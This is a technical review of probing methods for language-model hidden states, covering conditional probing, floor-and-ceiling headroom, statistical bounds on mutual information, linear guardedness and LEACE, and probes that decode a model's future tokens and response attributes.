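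This is also how it differs from the gain that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues defined in 2020 with control functions. Their gain was a conditional mutual information, which can be correctly calculated by subtracting the baseline when the baseline is a function of the hidden state and the probes are perfect. A probe from a restricted class may be unable to recover the word from the hidden state, so it matters whether the experimenter also supplies the word.

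### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Conditional probing measures a gain in bits but not how large the gain could have been. A small gain may mean that the model missed most of the available information or that little was available. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging a probe's score against two reference points. The experimenter first names some restricted information $O$, such as simple features of the input, and the full input $I$. For a numerical target $Y$, the floor and the ceiling are the highest $R^2$ that any predictor could reach from each:

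$$\rho_O^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \rho_I^2=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The headroom is the gap between them, and a probe with score $R_h^2$ recovers the share

$$U=\frac{R_h^2-\rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2}.$$

The hidden state is a function of the input, so no probe on it can truly exceed the ceiling. But the hidden state may have lost some of the simple features, so a probe can fall below the floor, which makes the share negative. Hewitt's imaginary hidden state would have a negative share for this reason. Garg therefore also defines a version in which the probe receives $O$ alongside the hidden state, as in conditional probing.

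Garg tested the idea on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies of the same effect. Each study $i$ reports an estimate $x_i$ and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$. The studies' true effects differ, with a variance $\tau^2$ that is not in the model's input. The correct weight for a study is $1/(\sigma_i^2+\tau^2)$. For example, a study with a sampling variance of 0.1 has a weight of 5 if $\tau^2$ is 0.1, but only 2 if it is 0.4. To weight the studies well, the model has to infer $\tau^2$ from how widely the estimates scatter.

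The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of the weights. The restricted information was only the sampling variances, and the full input also included the estimates. Garg simulated the data, so numerical integration could give the exact floor and ceiling. After training, the model received a different kind of data, in which most of the variance came from sampling noise and the scatter of the estimates was less informative about $\tau^2$. These results are for the largest model, which has 794,000 parameters.

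| | Floor | Ceiling | Probe $R^2$ | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights, training distribution | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Sum of weights, after the shift | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| $\tau^2$, training distribution | 0 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| $\tau^2$, after the shift | 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information to recover. The ceiling fell too, and the share recovered stayed near 0.8. The lower score alone could be mistaken for a failure of the model's internal representation. So could the smaller gain from conditional probing, which fell from 0.58 to 0.31 with linear probes because the headroom had roughly halved.

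Although the share was stable, the model's predictions became worse after the shift relative to those of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$. For all but the smallest model, prediction error was within 3 per cent of the estimator's on the training distribution, but 2.1 to 2.6 times as large as the estimator's after the shift. Some of this gap must come from the estimator's knowledge of $\tau^2$, which is a greater advantage when the data reveal less about $\tau^2$. The model may also have made worse use of the information it had, which a probe does not test.

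Garg derives two ways for headroom to vanish. Let the target be a function of $O$ and a hidden variable $Z$, here $\tau^2$, and let $X$ be the part of the input that is not in $O$. If changing $Z$ by one unit changes the target by at most $\lambda(O)$, and if the target varies by at most $M$ over all values of $Z$, then

$$\rho_I^2-\rho_O^2\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad \rho_I^2-\rho_O^2\le\frac{M^2\,I(X;Z\mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

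with the conditional mutual information in nats. The first bound is small when the target hardly depends on the hidden variable, and the floor then rises towards the ceiling. The second is small when the input reveals little about the hidden variable, which brings the ceiling down towards the floor. In the meta-analysis the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling fell by 0.35, so most of the loss was of the second kind.

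Raw scores can also make similar performance look different. Garg probed scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how deeply each cell was sequenced. The probe's $R^2$ was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another, while sequencing depth alone gave 0.60 and 0.13. After accounting for depth, the probe recovered similar shares, 57 and 52 per cent.

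### Four published probes against the text alone

Garg then computed floors for four well-known probing studies of language models and game-playing transformers by training ordinary predictors on surface features of the input. For text, these features were mostly n-grams, counts of short sequences of characters or words. The table shows some of the comparisons, scored by accuracy except for places.

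| Target | Floor | Published probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in New York City ($R^2$) | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | about zero or below |
| Othello board, black/white/empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board, mine/theirs/empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User attributes | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | too little headroom to tell |

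Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes to predict the coordinates of named places from the hidden states of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. Predicting the coordinates only from sequences of two to four characters in the name already gives an $R^2$ of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States, presumably because spelling is closely related to language and region. The published probes still close between 63 and 77 per cent of the gap between these scores and a perfect score of 1. Within New York City, though, the probes score 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger, which is no better than the score from character sequences alone (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.37). Names there often contain a borough or a number, so the probe scores are poor evidence that the models represent a map of the city.

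In Othello, placing a disc flips any of the opponent's discs caught in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. Li and colleagues (2022) reported that a transformer trained on lists of moves represents the resulting board. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc but does not compute the flips, and it beats the linear probe for black, white and empty squares. A nonlinear probe recovers 45 per cent of the headroom. Nanda and colleagues (2023) had relabelled the squares by whether the disc belongs to the player about to move, and with those labels a linear probe recovers 92 per cent. The flips are therefore linearly readable from the hidden state when discs are labelled relative to the player about to move, but not when they are labelled black or white.

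Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. In most of their datasets, a statement's wording does not predict whether it is true. But in two datasets of number comparisons, a predictor using only n-grams scores 0.97 to 0.99, so training and testing a probe on them provides little evidence about the hidden states. Transfer to another dataset is better evidence. When Garg trained the n-gram predictor on those two datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, it did no better than chance, while the published probes were right 97 per cent of the time.

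Chen and colleagues (2024) decoded users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat. Another model played the users, in conversations that were written to reveal these attributes. An n-gram classifier that reads the conversation does about as well as the probes, and the accuracy of every published probe for these attributes falls within the classifier's 95 per cent interval. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. This seems right, since a model could well represent something that the text makes obvious.

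These shares are less certain than those for meta-analysis. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Nobody can compute the ceiling for the other three targets, and Garg sets it to 1, which can only make the share too low. Estimating the ceiling below its true value inflates the share. For example, a probe with an $R^2$ of 0.7 and a floor of 0.2 recovers 71 per cent of the headroom under a true ceiling of 0.9, but appears to recover 83 per cent with an estimated ceiling of 0.8.

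An underestimated floor also inflates the share, and for text this may be the larger problem. The floor is defined as the best possible prediction from $O$. The character sequences in a place name nearly always determine the name, so the best possible prediction from them is about as good as from the name itself, and the true headroom is close to zero. The estimate of 0.61 is lower because the predictors that Garg trained on the n-grams had no other knowledge of geography, whereas Llama-2 had learned where places are from its training text. In these cases the floor is again a score for a particular class of predictors, and a more capable class would raise it. Garg advises choosing the comparison before looking at the probe's score and, where no single baseline is obviously right, reporting several that each include the one before.

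## Why a fitted probe gives no upper bound, and the exceptions

For any fixed probe, the target's entropy minus the probe's expected log loss is a lower bound on mutual information. Experimenters must estimate the expected loss from a test set, so the resulting bound holds only with a certain probability.

### Confidence bounds for held-out estimates

Once training is over, the probe is a fixed function. Its losses on new, independent examples are independent draws from one distribution, and their average $\hat L$ is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss $L$. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give the standard margin of error for such an average. If the loss always lies between 0 and $F$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ test examples

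$$|\hat L - L|\le F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Subtracting $\hat L$ and this margin from $H(Y)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information with confidence $1-\delta$, provided the experimenter knows $H(Y)$, for example because the labels are balanced by design. With $F=5$ nats, 10,000 test examples and 98 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.076 nats. The theorem by Xu and colleagues gave 0.30 nats for the same numbers, plus a term for the complexity of the class, because it must hold for every probe in the class at once.

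The cap on the loss matters because a test set can miss rare examples with very large losses. Suppose a probe gives the true label a probability of $2^{-1000}$ on one example in 10,000. Such examples add 0.1 bits to the expected loss, yet a test set of 2,500 has a 78 per cent chance of containing none. Mixing 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the probe's predictions prevents such large losses. For a yes-or-no target, it caps the loss on each example at 5.3 nats (7.6 bits) and adds at most 0.015 bits to it.

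A common shortcut is to calculate a lower limit from the standard error. If the gain over the baseline averages 0.10 bits with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits over 2,500 examples, the standard error is 0.01 bits, and an approximate 95 per cent lower limit is $0.10-1.645\times0.01=0.084$ bits. This assumes that the examples are independent, but hidden states from the same text are not. If the 2,500 states came from 25 texts, and all states from one text had the same gain, there would be only 25 independent observations, so the standard error would be 0.1 bits and the lower limit would be below zero.

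A probe's score on its training examples does not give a valid lower bound on the information in the hidden states. A probe that has memorised the results of coin flips would make them appear to contain nearly one bit of information about each flip.

Leakage between the splits has the same effect but is harder to notice. Suppose an experimenter flips a coin for each of 1,000 texts, labels 20 hidden states from that text with the result, and divides the 20,000 states at random into training and test sets. Almost every text then has states in both sets, so a probe can predict the test labels by matching each state to its text. If the experimenter instead keeps all the states from a text in the same set, test accuracy falls to about chance. The score from the random split shows that the hidden states identify these particular texts, but it gives no bound on what can be decoded from new ones.

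### The best of many layers

Experimenters often train a probe at every layer and report the best result. Suppose a model has 40 layers with no information about the target, and the estimated gains are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard error of 0.01 bits. The best layer will show a gain of about 0.022 bits on average, because the expected maximum of 40 independent standard normal values is 2.16. The chance of at least one layer exceeding the usual 95 per cent limit of 0.016 bits is $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87 per cent.

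Log loss makes the problem somewhat milder than this, because a probe that has fitted noise has a true gain below zero. For a balanced yes-or-no target and a standard error of 0.01 bits, that true gain would be about −0.003 bits with 100 test examples and −0.035 bits with 1,000. Accuracy carries no such penalty for fitting noise, so with 1,000 test examples and balanced labels, the best of 40 probes on uninformative layers will average 53.4 per cent accuracy.

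Choosing the layer on validation data and then testing only that layer avoids the bias. An experimenter who wants to report all 40 layers can instead divide the permitted error rate by 40, which raises the margin from 1.645 to 3.02 standard errors, or 0.030 bits in this example. This correction is valid even if the layers are not independent, though it is then stricter than necessary. Neighbouring layers share much of their content. If every pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the expected maximum would be only 0.007 bits.

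Selecting the highest of several estimated lower bounds causes problems only because the estimates have sampling error. The maximum of several true lower bounds is also a true lower bound, and Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) use this fact in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. They wanted to know how many of the 768 numbers in a hidden state, which they call neurons, a probe needs to predict grammatical properties such as tense. Their probe fits a Gaussian distribution to the hidden states of each class and computes the probability of each class by Bayes' rule. The Gaussian for a subset of neurons uses the matching entries of the full mean and covariance, so a single fit gives a probe for every subset.

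They added up to 50 neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that gave the highest likelihood on validation data, and then scored the probes on test data. After a certain number of neurons, the estimated information began to fall. The true value cannot fall, because a larger set of neurons contains everything in the smaller one. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and to hidden states that are not really Gaussian. They therefore assign to a set of neurons $C$ the highest estimate for any of its subsets:

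$$\max_{C'\subseteq C}\left[H(Y)-L(q_{C'})\right]\le I(h_C;Y).$$

This effectively enlarges the probe class to include probes that ignore some neurons. Taking the maximum over estimates biases the result upward, but probably only slightly, because the estimates for overlapping sets are highly correlated. The bounds can't be added together, because different neurons may carry the same information. For example, if two neurons each copy the same fair coin flip, adding their bounds could give two bits, although the pair holds only one bit about the flip.

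On average over 36 languages, the probe gained little from additional neurons after about 35 from multilingual BERT and about 10 from fastText. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that BERT spreads grammatical information across more neurons than fastText does. Part of the difference could come from the probe, if Gaussians fit BERT's hidden states less well than fastText's vectors.

### A limit on how much information anyone can certify

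McAllester and Stratos proved a limit that applies to every method of estimation. Suppose a method turns $N$ samples of a pair $(X,Y)$ into a number $B$, and that for every possible distribution, $B$ is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any $N\ge50$, with probability at least 0.96,

$$B\le 2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

With 10,000 samples the limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits. With a million it is 47 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) derives a related limit and describes the required sample size as exponential in the mutual information.

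The proof uses the fact that mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of $X$, so any lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy. Given a distribution with a very large number of outcomes, we can construct another that keeps the $kN^2$ most probable outcomes, for some constant $k$, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over $kN^2$ others. The new distribution has at most $2kN^2$ outcomes, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$.

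Each of the rarer outcomes has a probability of at most $1/(kN^2)$ under either distribution. A sample of $N$ contains fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any rare outcome occurs twice is below $1/(2k)$, or half a per cent for $k=100$. If none does, we cannot tell from the pattern of repetitions which distribution produced the sample. McAllester and Stratos treat this pattern as all that a sample shows about entropy. A method that is safe for the new distribution must therefore usually return a value below $\ln(2kN^2)$ for the original distribution too, however large the original's entropy is.

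This hardly affects probes for a yes-or-no label, where the mutual information is at most one bit and a few thousand examples are enough to estimate the label frequencies. It matters more for the mutual information between two hidden states. If the states at two layers each identify the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies for the last token, their mutual information equals the entropy of the prompts, which can be hundreds of bits. A probe can give an upper bound on the uncertainty about one state given the other, but bounding the mutual information from below also requires a lower bound on the first state's entropy, and no sample of realistic size can provide a large one. The same applies to any target with a large unknown entropy, such as a long stretch of text.

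An estimator can get around the limit by making assumptions about the distribution or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest fitting one model to $X$ alone and another to $X$ given $Y$, then subtracting their log losses. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. On pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2, while six estimators built on lower bounds gave between 4.9 and 62.0. McAllester and Stratos had tuned every estimator to the known answer, which is impossible with real data. For pairs of related news articles, they estimated 120 bits. When they shuffled the pairs, the estimate was −2.4 bits, although mutual information is never negative.

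### Why a failed probe does not show absence

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives four possible reasons for a probe's failure: the information may be absent, the probe may have too little capacity, there may be too few examples, or training may have gone wrong. The last three correspond to the three parts of the divergence between the fitted probe and the true probabilities, which can be arbitrarily large. A lower bound of zero is therefore compatible with any amount of information up to the target's entropy.

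Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, proves how extreme the gap can be. Wu considers a memory made of one-bit cells and a reader that may look at no more than $r$ of them, choosing each cell in the light of what it has already found. The memory has to store $N$ independent fair bits. For each bit $X_i$, Wu draws $r$ random bits and stores them together with the exclusive or of $X_i$ and all of them:

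$$Q_{i0}=X_i\oplus R_{i1}\oplus\dots\oplus R_{ir},\qquad Q_{ij}=R_{ij}\quad(1\le j\le r).$$

For example, let $r=2$, $X_i=1$ and the random bits be 0 and 1. The cells contain 0, 0 and 1, and their exclusive or is $X_i=1$. Someone who sees only two of the three cells learns nothing about $X_i$, because the unseen cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The full memory contains all $N$ bits, but a reader limited to $r$ cells gains no information about any of them and is wrong half the time. With $r+1$ reads, it can recover any one bit without error. The encoding is also invertible, and undoing it gives a memory of the same size with the same information, in which each $X_i$ has its own cell and can be recovered with a single read. Wu notes that the best reduction in log loss available to readers limited to $r$ cells is a case of V-information, so undoing the encoding raises V-information about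 each bit from zero to its maximum while mutual information stays the same.

Probes are restricted differently from these readers. A linear probe reads all the numbers in the hidden state at once, and Wu warns against equating a cell with a neuron. The theorem also describes a worst case, and there is no sign that training produces such encodings.

### Steering where decoders fail

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides evidence from real models by studying function vectors. A function vector is the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding a multiple of it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt can make the model do the task without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of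 72 task-model combinations.

For each combination, Nadaf also tried to read the correct answer from the hidden states of prompts without examples, before adding any vector. The main decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer and needs no training. Decoding counted as successful if the correct token was among the ten most probable in more than 10 per cent of cases at some layer, and steering if it gave the correct answer in more than 10 per cent of cases.

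Steering and decoding with the logit lens both succeeded in 58 combinations and both failed in one. In three, only decoding worked. In the other ten, steering worked although the logit lens did not decode the answer at any layer.

Nadaf then tried two trained decoders. One was the tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each layer's hidden state before the output step. The other was a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, tested on words it had not seen in training. The probe had to score at least 0.05 above a control task with shuffled labels. The table gives three examples. Steering scores are the share of correct answers, and decoder scores are the share with the right token in the top ten.

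| Task and model | Steering | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Nonlinear probe | Probe minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama base | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.27 |
| First letter, Gemma instruct | 1.00 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.57 |
| First letter, Llama instruct | 0.96 | 0.047 | 0.128 | 0.493 | 0.18 |

The nonlinear probe decoded the answer in five of the ten combinations. Anyone who had used only the two lenses would have wrongly concluded that nearly all of these answers were missing. In the other five combinations, all three decoders failed, but steering succeeded 46 to 90 per cent of the time.

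Those five are weaker evidence of unreadable information than they seem. Three involve the colour of an object. There are so few colour words that the control probe, trained on shuffled labels, put the right one in its top ten at least 88 per cent of the time, which left the real probe almost no room to do better. A fourth involves synonyms. Nadaf had 88 words for this task, so the probe trained on about 70 and probably never saw many of the correct answers for the remaining words. It may have failed because it had too few examples.

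Steering also changes what the model computes, rather than only revealing an answer that was already there. The prompt determines the answer, so a hidden state that identifies the prompt has full mutual information with the answer. After Nadaf adds the vector, the later layers can compute the answer, using attention to fetch the relevant word from earlier positions. In Mistral instruct, the logit lens found an object's colour 1.2 per cent of the time without steering and 91.8 per cent of the time at a later layer with it. In Llama base, the first letter stayed almost unreadable even after steering. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation rather than answers, which fits the results. We would expect a decoder to fail on the unsteered states if the model had not yet done the computation.

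### What can bound the information from above

The simplest upper bound on the information a hidden state carries about a target is the target's entropy. A good probe can give a lower bound close to the entropy, which leaves little uncertainty about the true amount. For English parts of speech in BERT, the entropy is only 0.23 bits above the lower bound from Pimentel and colleagues' probe.

When a target has too many possible values to count, any model that assigns probabilities to it still gives an upper bound on its entropy, because the model's expected log loss is never below the entropy. If a language model predicts 20-token continuations with an average loss of 3 bits per token, their entropy is at most 60 bits, so no hidden state can hold more than 60 bits of information about them. McAllester and Stratos point out that their limit on lower bounds does not apply to upper bounds like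 this one. With $N$ samples, the margin of error for an upper bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, even when the entropy is large.

A known bottleneck also sets an upper bound. A state that must pass through a 10-bit code carries at most 10 bits about anything, and Wu's reader can get at most $r$ bits from $r$ cells. For an ordinary hidden state, this bound is too high to be useful, because 768 numbers of 16 bits each could hold 12,288 bits.

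If both the code and the target have few possible values, an experimenter can estimate their joint frequencies directly. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) turns such a table into an interval with an upper as well as a lower end. For $M_x$ codes and $M_y$ labels, the number of examples

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2^{M_xM_y}-2}{\alpha}\right\rceil$$

ensures with probability $1-\alpha$ that the absolute errors in the table add up to no more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a yes-or-no label takes 1,707 examples for four codes and about 278,000 for a thousand.

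Noise works as a bottleneck too. If someone adds independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the $d$ numbers in a hidden state, and these have an average variance of $P$, Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives

$$I(h+\text{noise};Y)\le\frac d2\log_2\left(1+\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

When signal and noise have equal variance, 768 numbers can still carry 384 bits. Lowering the limit to one bit requires noise with about 550 times the variance of the signal. The bound also applies only to what a reader can learn from the noisy state, so it doesn't cover a model that runs without the noise.

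V-information allows upper bounds for one probe class at a time. For linear probes with bounded weights, training can get arbitrarily close to the best fit on the sample, as the theorem by Xu and colleagues requires. Adding the theorem's margin, which is often wide, to the estimated V-information gives an upper bound on what this class can extract.

### Equal class means and linear probes

*LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for removing a property from hidden states, proves that linear probes have zero V-information about the property if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every label. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) calls a representation guarded against a property, relative to a probe class, if the class has less than some small amount $\varepsilon$ of V-information about that property.

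Let $\mu$ be that common average, let the probe compute $z(h)=b+Wh$, and let the loss $\ell(z,y)$ be convex in $z$, as log loss after a softmax is. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applied to the examples with label $y$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(b+Wh,y)\mid Y=y\right]\ge\ell\left(b+W\,\mathbb{E}[h\mid Y=y],\,y\right)=\ell(b+W\mu,\,y).$$

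Averaged over the labels, the probe's expected loss is at least that of a predictor that always returns $b+W\mu$, so no linear probe can beat the best constant prediction.

For log loss, the converse follows from a derivative. The best constant prediction gives each label $i$ its frequency $\pi_i$. At this prediction, the derivative of the expected loss in nats with respect to the weights for label $i$ is

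$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\pi_i-\mathbf 1[Y=i])\,h\right]=\pi_i\left(\mathbb{E}[h]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid Y=i]\right).$$

If the class averages differ, some derivative is not zero, and a small change to the weights lowers the loss.

Wu's encoding meets the condition because each cell, taken alone, is a fair coin flip whatever the value of $X_i$, so the average memory is the same for both values. As in the exclusive-or example, even a linear logistic probe that reads every cell at once gains nothing.

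Even when the condition holds, a nonlinear probe can still predict the label, and so can a linear probe judged by a different score. Suppose labels A and B are equally frequent and the hidden state is a single number. The number is always 0 for A, and for B it is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so a logistic probe does no better than if it ignored the number. But a nonlinear probe that checks whether the number is 0 is always right, and the mutual information is one bit. A linear threshold that answers B below −0.5 is right 87.5 per cent of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because counting errors is not a convex loss.

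*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. In the previous example, ranking the states from high to low places A above B 75 per cent of the time.

To make the averages equal, LEACE first rescales the hidden states so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. It then removes the directions that covary with the label and undoes the rescaling. Of all affine maps that make the averages equal, this one changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. The averages are exactly equal only on the examples used to compute the map, so a probe may still find small differences on new ones.

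A guarantee about linear probes may also not hold for what the model computes next. Ravfogel and colleagues use a version of the exclusive-or example, in which the target depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign. A four-class softmax classifier can identify which quadrant a state is in, and the quadrant determines the target. The classifier's logits are linear in the hidden state, but picking the largest is not linear. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a two-class classifier and a yes-or-no target if the predicted probabilities are restricted to two values. A language model chooses each output token from many thousands, so its choice can reveal a property that no linear probe could read from the last hidden state.

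## Decoding the model's future tokens and responses, 2023 to 2026

A probe's target can also be text that the model has not written yet. Let $X_{t+k}$ be the token that the model itself goes on to write $k$ positions after position $t$, so that $k=1$ is the next token. What a probe class $V$ can decode about it from the hidden state $h_\ell^t$ is again V-information:

$$I_V(h_\ell^t\to X_{t+k})=H_V(X_{t+k}\mid\varnothing)-H_V(X_{t+k}\mid h_\ell^t).$$

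When a probe predicts an attribute of the whole response $Y$, such as its length, the target is $g(Y)$, where $g$ computes the attribute from the finished text. When the target is a token and the probe is an ordinary softmax classifier, the no-input baseline assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

This quantity can be low even for a token that the model is certain to write, because at position $t+k-1$ the model's attention heads can draw on the hidden states at every earlier position, not only the one at $t$. To end a line with a rhyme for "fright", for instance, the model can attend to "fright" just before it writes the rhyme, so the hidden states in between need not contain readable information about the rhyme. Those hidden states still identify all the preceding text, by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem. Access to earlier positions therefore affects V-information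 but not mutual information.

Sampling limits how well a probe can predict what the model will write. Suppose that every context leaves the model with a 70/30 choice between two words, and that half the contexts favour each word. Across contexts, the chosen word has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the full context and the model's exact probabilities still leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so no probe can gain more than 0.12 bits or be right more than 70 per cent of the time. With greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, the context determines the word, and the same hidden states contain the full bit of information about it.

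The noise also builds up with distance. If a text has a yes-or-no topic that switches with a probability of 10 per cent at each step, a hidden state that reveals the current topic exactly holds 0.53 bits about the topic one step later but only 0.02 bits about it eight steps later. Most of the experiments below use greedy decoding, so sampled text would probably give lower scores.

### Future Lens

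Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tried to read tokens beyond the next one from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model. They trained two kinds of linear probe. One maps the hidden state directly to vocabulary logits. The other predicts the model's last-layer hidden state at a later position, then applies the model's own output step to it.

Pal and colleagues also used the model itself as a decoder. For example, the expected continuation of "Madison Square Garden is located in" is "New York City". They took the hidden state at "in" and substituted it for the last hidden state of an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", at the same layer. If the model then predicts "New York City", the transplanted state held those words in a form that the later layers could use. In another version, they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors, trained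 separately for each layer to make the model's predictions after the transplant match the original ones.

The trained prompt worked best. For the token after the next ($k=2$), it matched GPT-J's own prediction more than 48 per cent of the time, against 20.1 per cent for a bigram model, which uses only how often one token follows another. At layer 14, where the trained prompt did best, the linear probes were right about 25 per cent of the time and the hand-written prompts about 20 per cent. The next token was easiest to decode at the last layer, and later tokens in the middle of the network.

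The 48 per cent applies to favourable positions, because Pal and colleagues tested only where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in that prediction, from 26 per cent where confidence was below 30 per cent to 95 per cent where it was above 90. Memorised names don't seem to explain the result, since accuracy on names of several tokens was 44 per cent.

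The phrase "a single hidden state" is a larger problem, because the decoder in the transplant methods also receives the tokens generated between that state and the token it predicts. To predict "York", it gets the hidden state at "in" and the word "New". The linear probes get only the hidden state, so some of the gap between 25 and 48 per cent may come from the extra token. In conditional probing terms, the transplant measures what the hidden state adds once the tokens in between are known. The matching baseline would be GPT-J with the same prompt and the same tokens but an uninformative hidden state, and a bigram table is a weak substitute for a model of that size.

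### Prepared for later, or a by-product

A hidden state may hold information about later tokens for two reasons, which Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at position $t$ that does not help predict the next token but will help later. With breadcrumbs, the information most useful for predicting the next token is also useful later. A probe gives the same score in either case, so they varied the training instead.

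A transformer uses the same weights at every position. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights as used at position $i$, and $L_j$ for the log loss on the prediction made at position $j$. Ordinary training follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_j L_j=\sum_j\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial\theta_j}+\sum_j\sum_{i<j}\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

The double sum adjusts the computation at earlier positions so that it helps later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine drop the double sum and call the result myopic training. A myopically trained model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training no longer shapes those states for later use. The myopia gap is the difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one.

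Ordinary training produced pre-caching on a synthetic task that a model can solve only by pre-caching. Myopic training also hurt performance on integer multiplication, according to *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens*, a summary of the paper. On natural language, a small GPT-2-style model did about equally well with ordinary and myopic training, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. The gap became noticeable in larger models, and Wu, Morris and Levine conclude that larger models prepare for future tokens in a way that small ones do not.

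The myopia gap measures how much preparation improves predictions, not how much a probe can decode. Two models with no gap between them could both contain a lot of information about later tokens.

### Attributes of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict six attributes of the whole response, rather than single tokens, from the hidden states that produce the response's first token.

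| Attribute | What the model has to do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Length | follow an instruction | number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | solve a maths problem | number of steps |
| Character | continue a story with a new animal | one of four classes |
| Answer | explain briefly, then choose an option | one of five options |
| Confidence | answer a hard multiple-choice question | right or wrong |
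| Factual consistency | discuss a claim, then agree or disagree | verdict correct or not |

Dong and colleagues trained probes with one hidden layer on four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on their base models. The predictions for length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values for the instruction-tuned models and more weakly for the base models. On the other four targets, the probes did clearly better than random guessing. They also kept some of their accuracy when tested on a different dataset for the same task, such as a second collection of maths problems. Within a model family, probes usually scored higher on larger models.

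Dong and colleagues searched over eleven probe widths and all layers, then reported the test score of the best combination. If they also chose the combination by its test score, the reported scores are somewhat too high, but this is unlikely to explain why probes generalize to another dataset.

The choice of baseline matters more. Dong and colleagues say a model exhibits response planning if a probe predicts an attribute of the response better than chance. But with greedy decoding, the prompt determines the entire response, and much of the response is predictable from the prompt's wording. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a complicated maths problem takes more steps than a simple one. Garg's comparisons with predictors that use only the text showed how much this can matter. A similar text-only baseline for each of the six attributes would separate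 what the model has computed about its response from what is obvious in the request. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested whether the information they decode influences the response.

Dong and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own forecasts by asking each model to estimate the length of its answer before giving it. The base models' estimates had almost no rank correlation with the actual lengths. Most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, and all fell far short of the probes. The researchers infer that the models cannot fully express what their hidden states contain. This is plausible, though each probe also had a large set of its model's actual responses to learn from.

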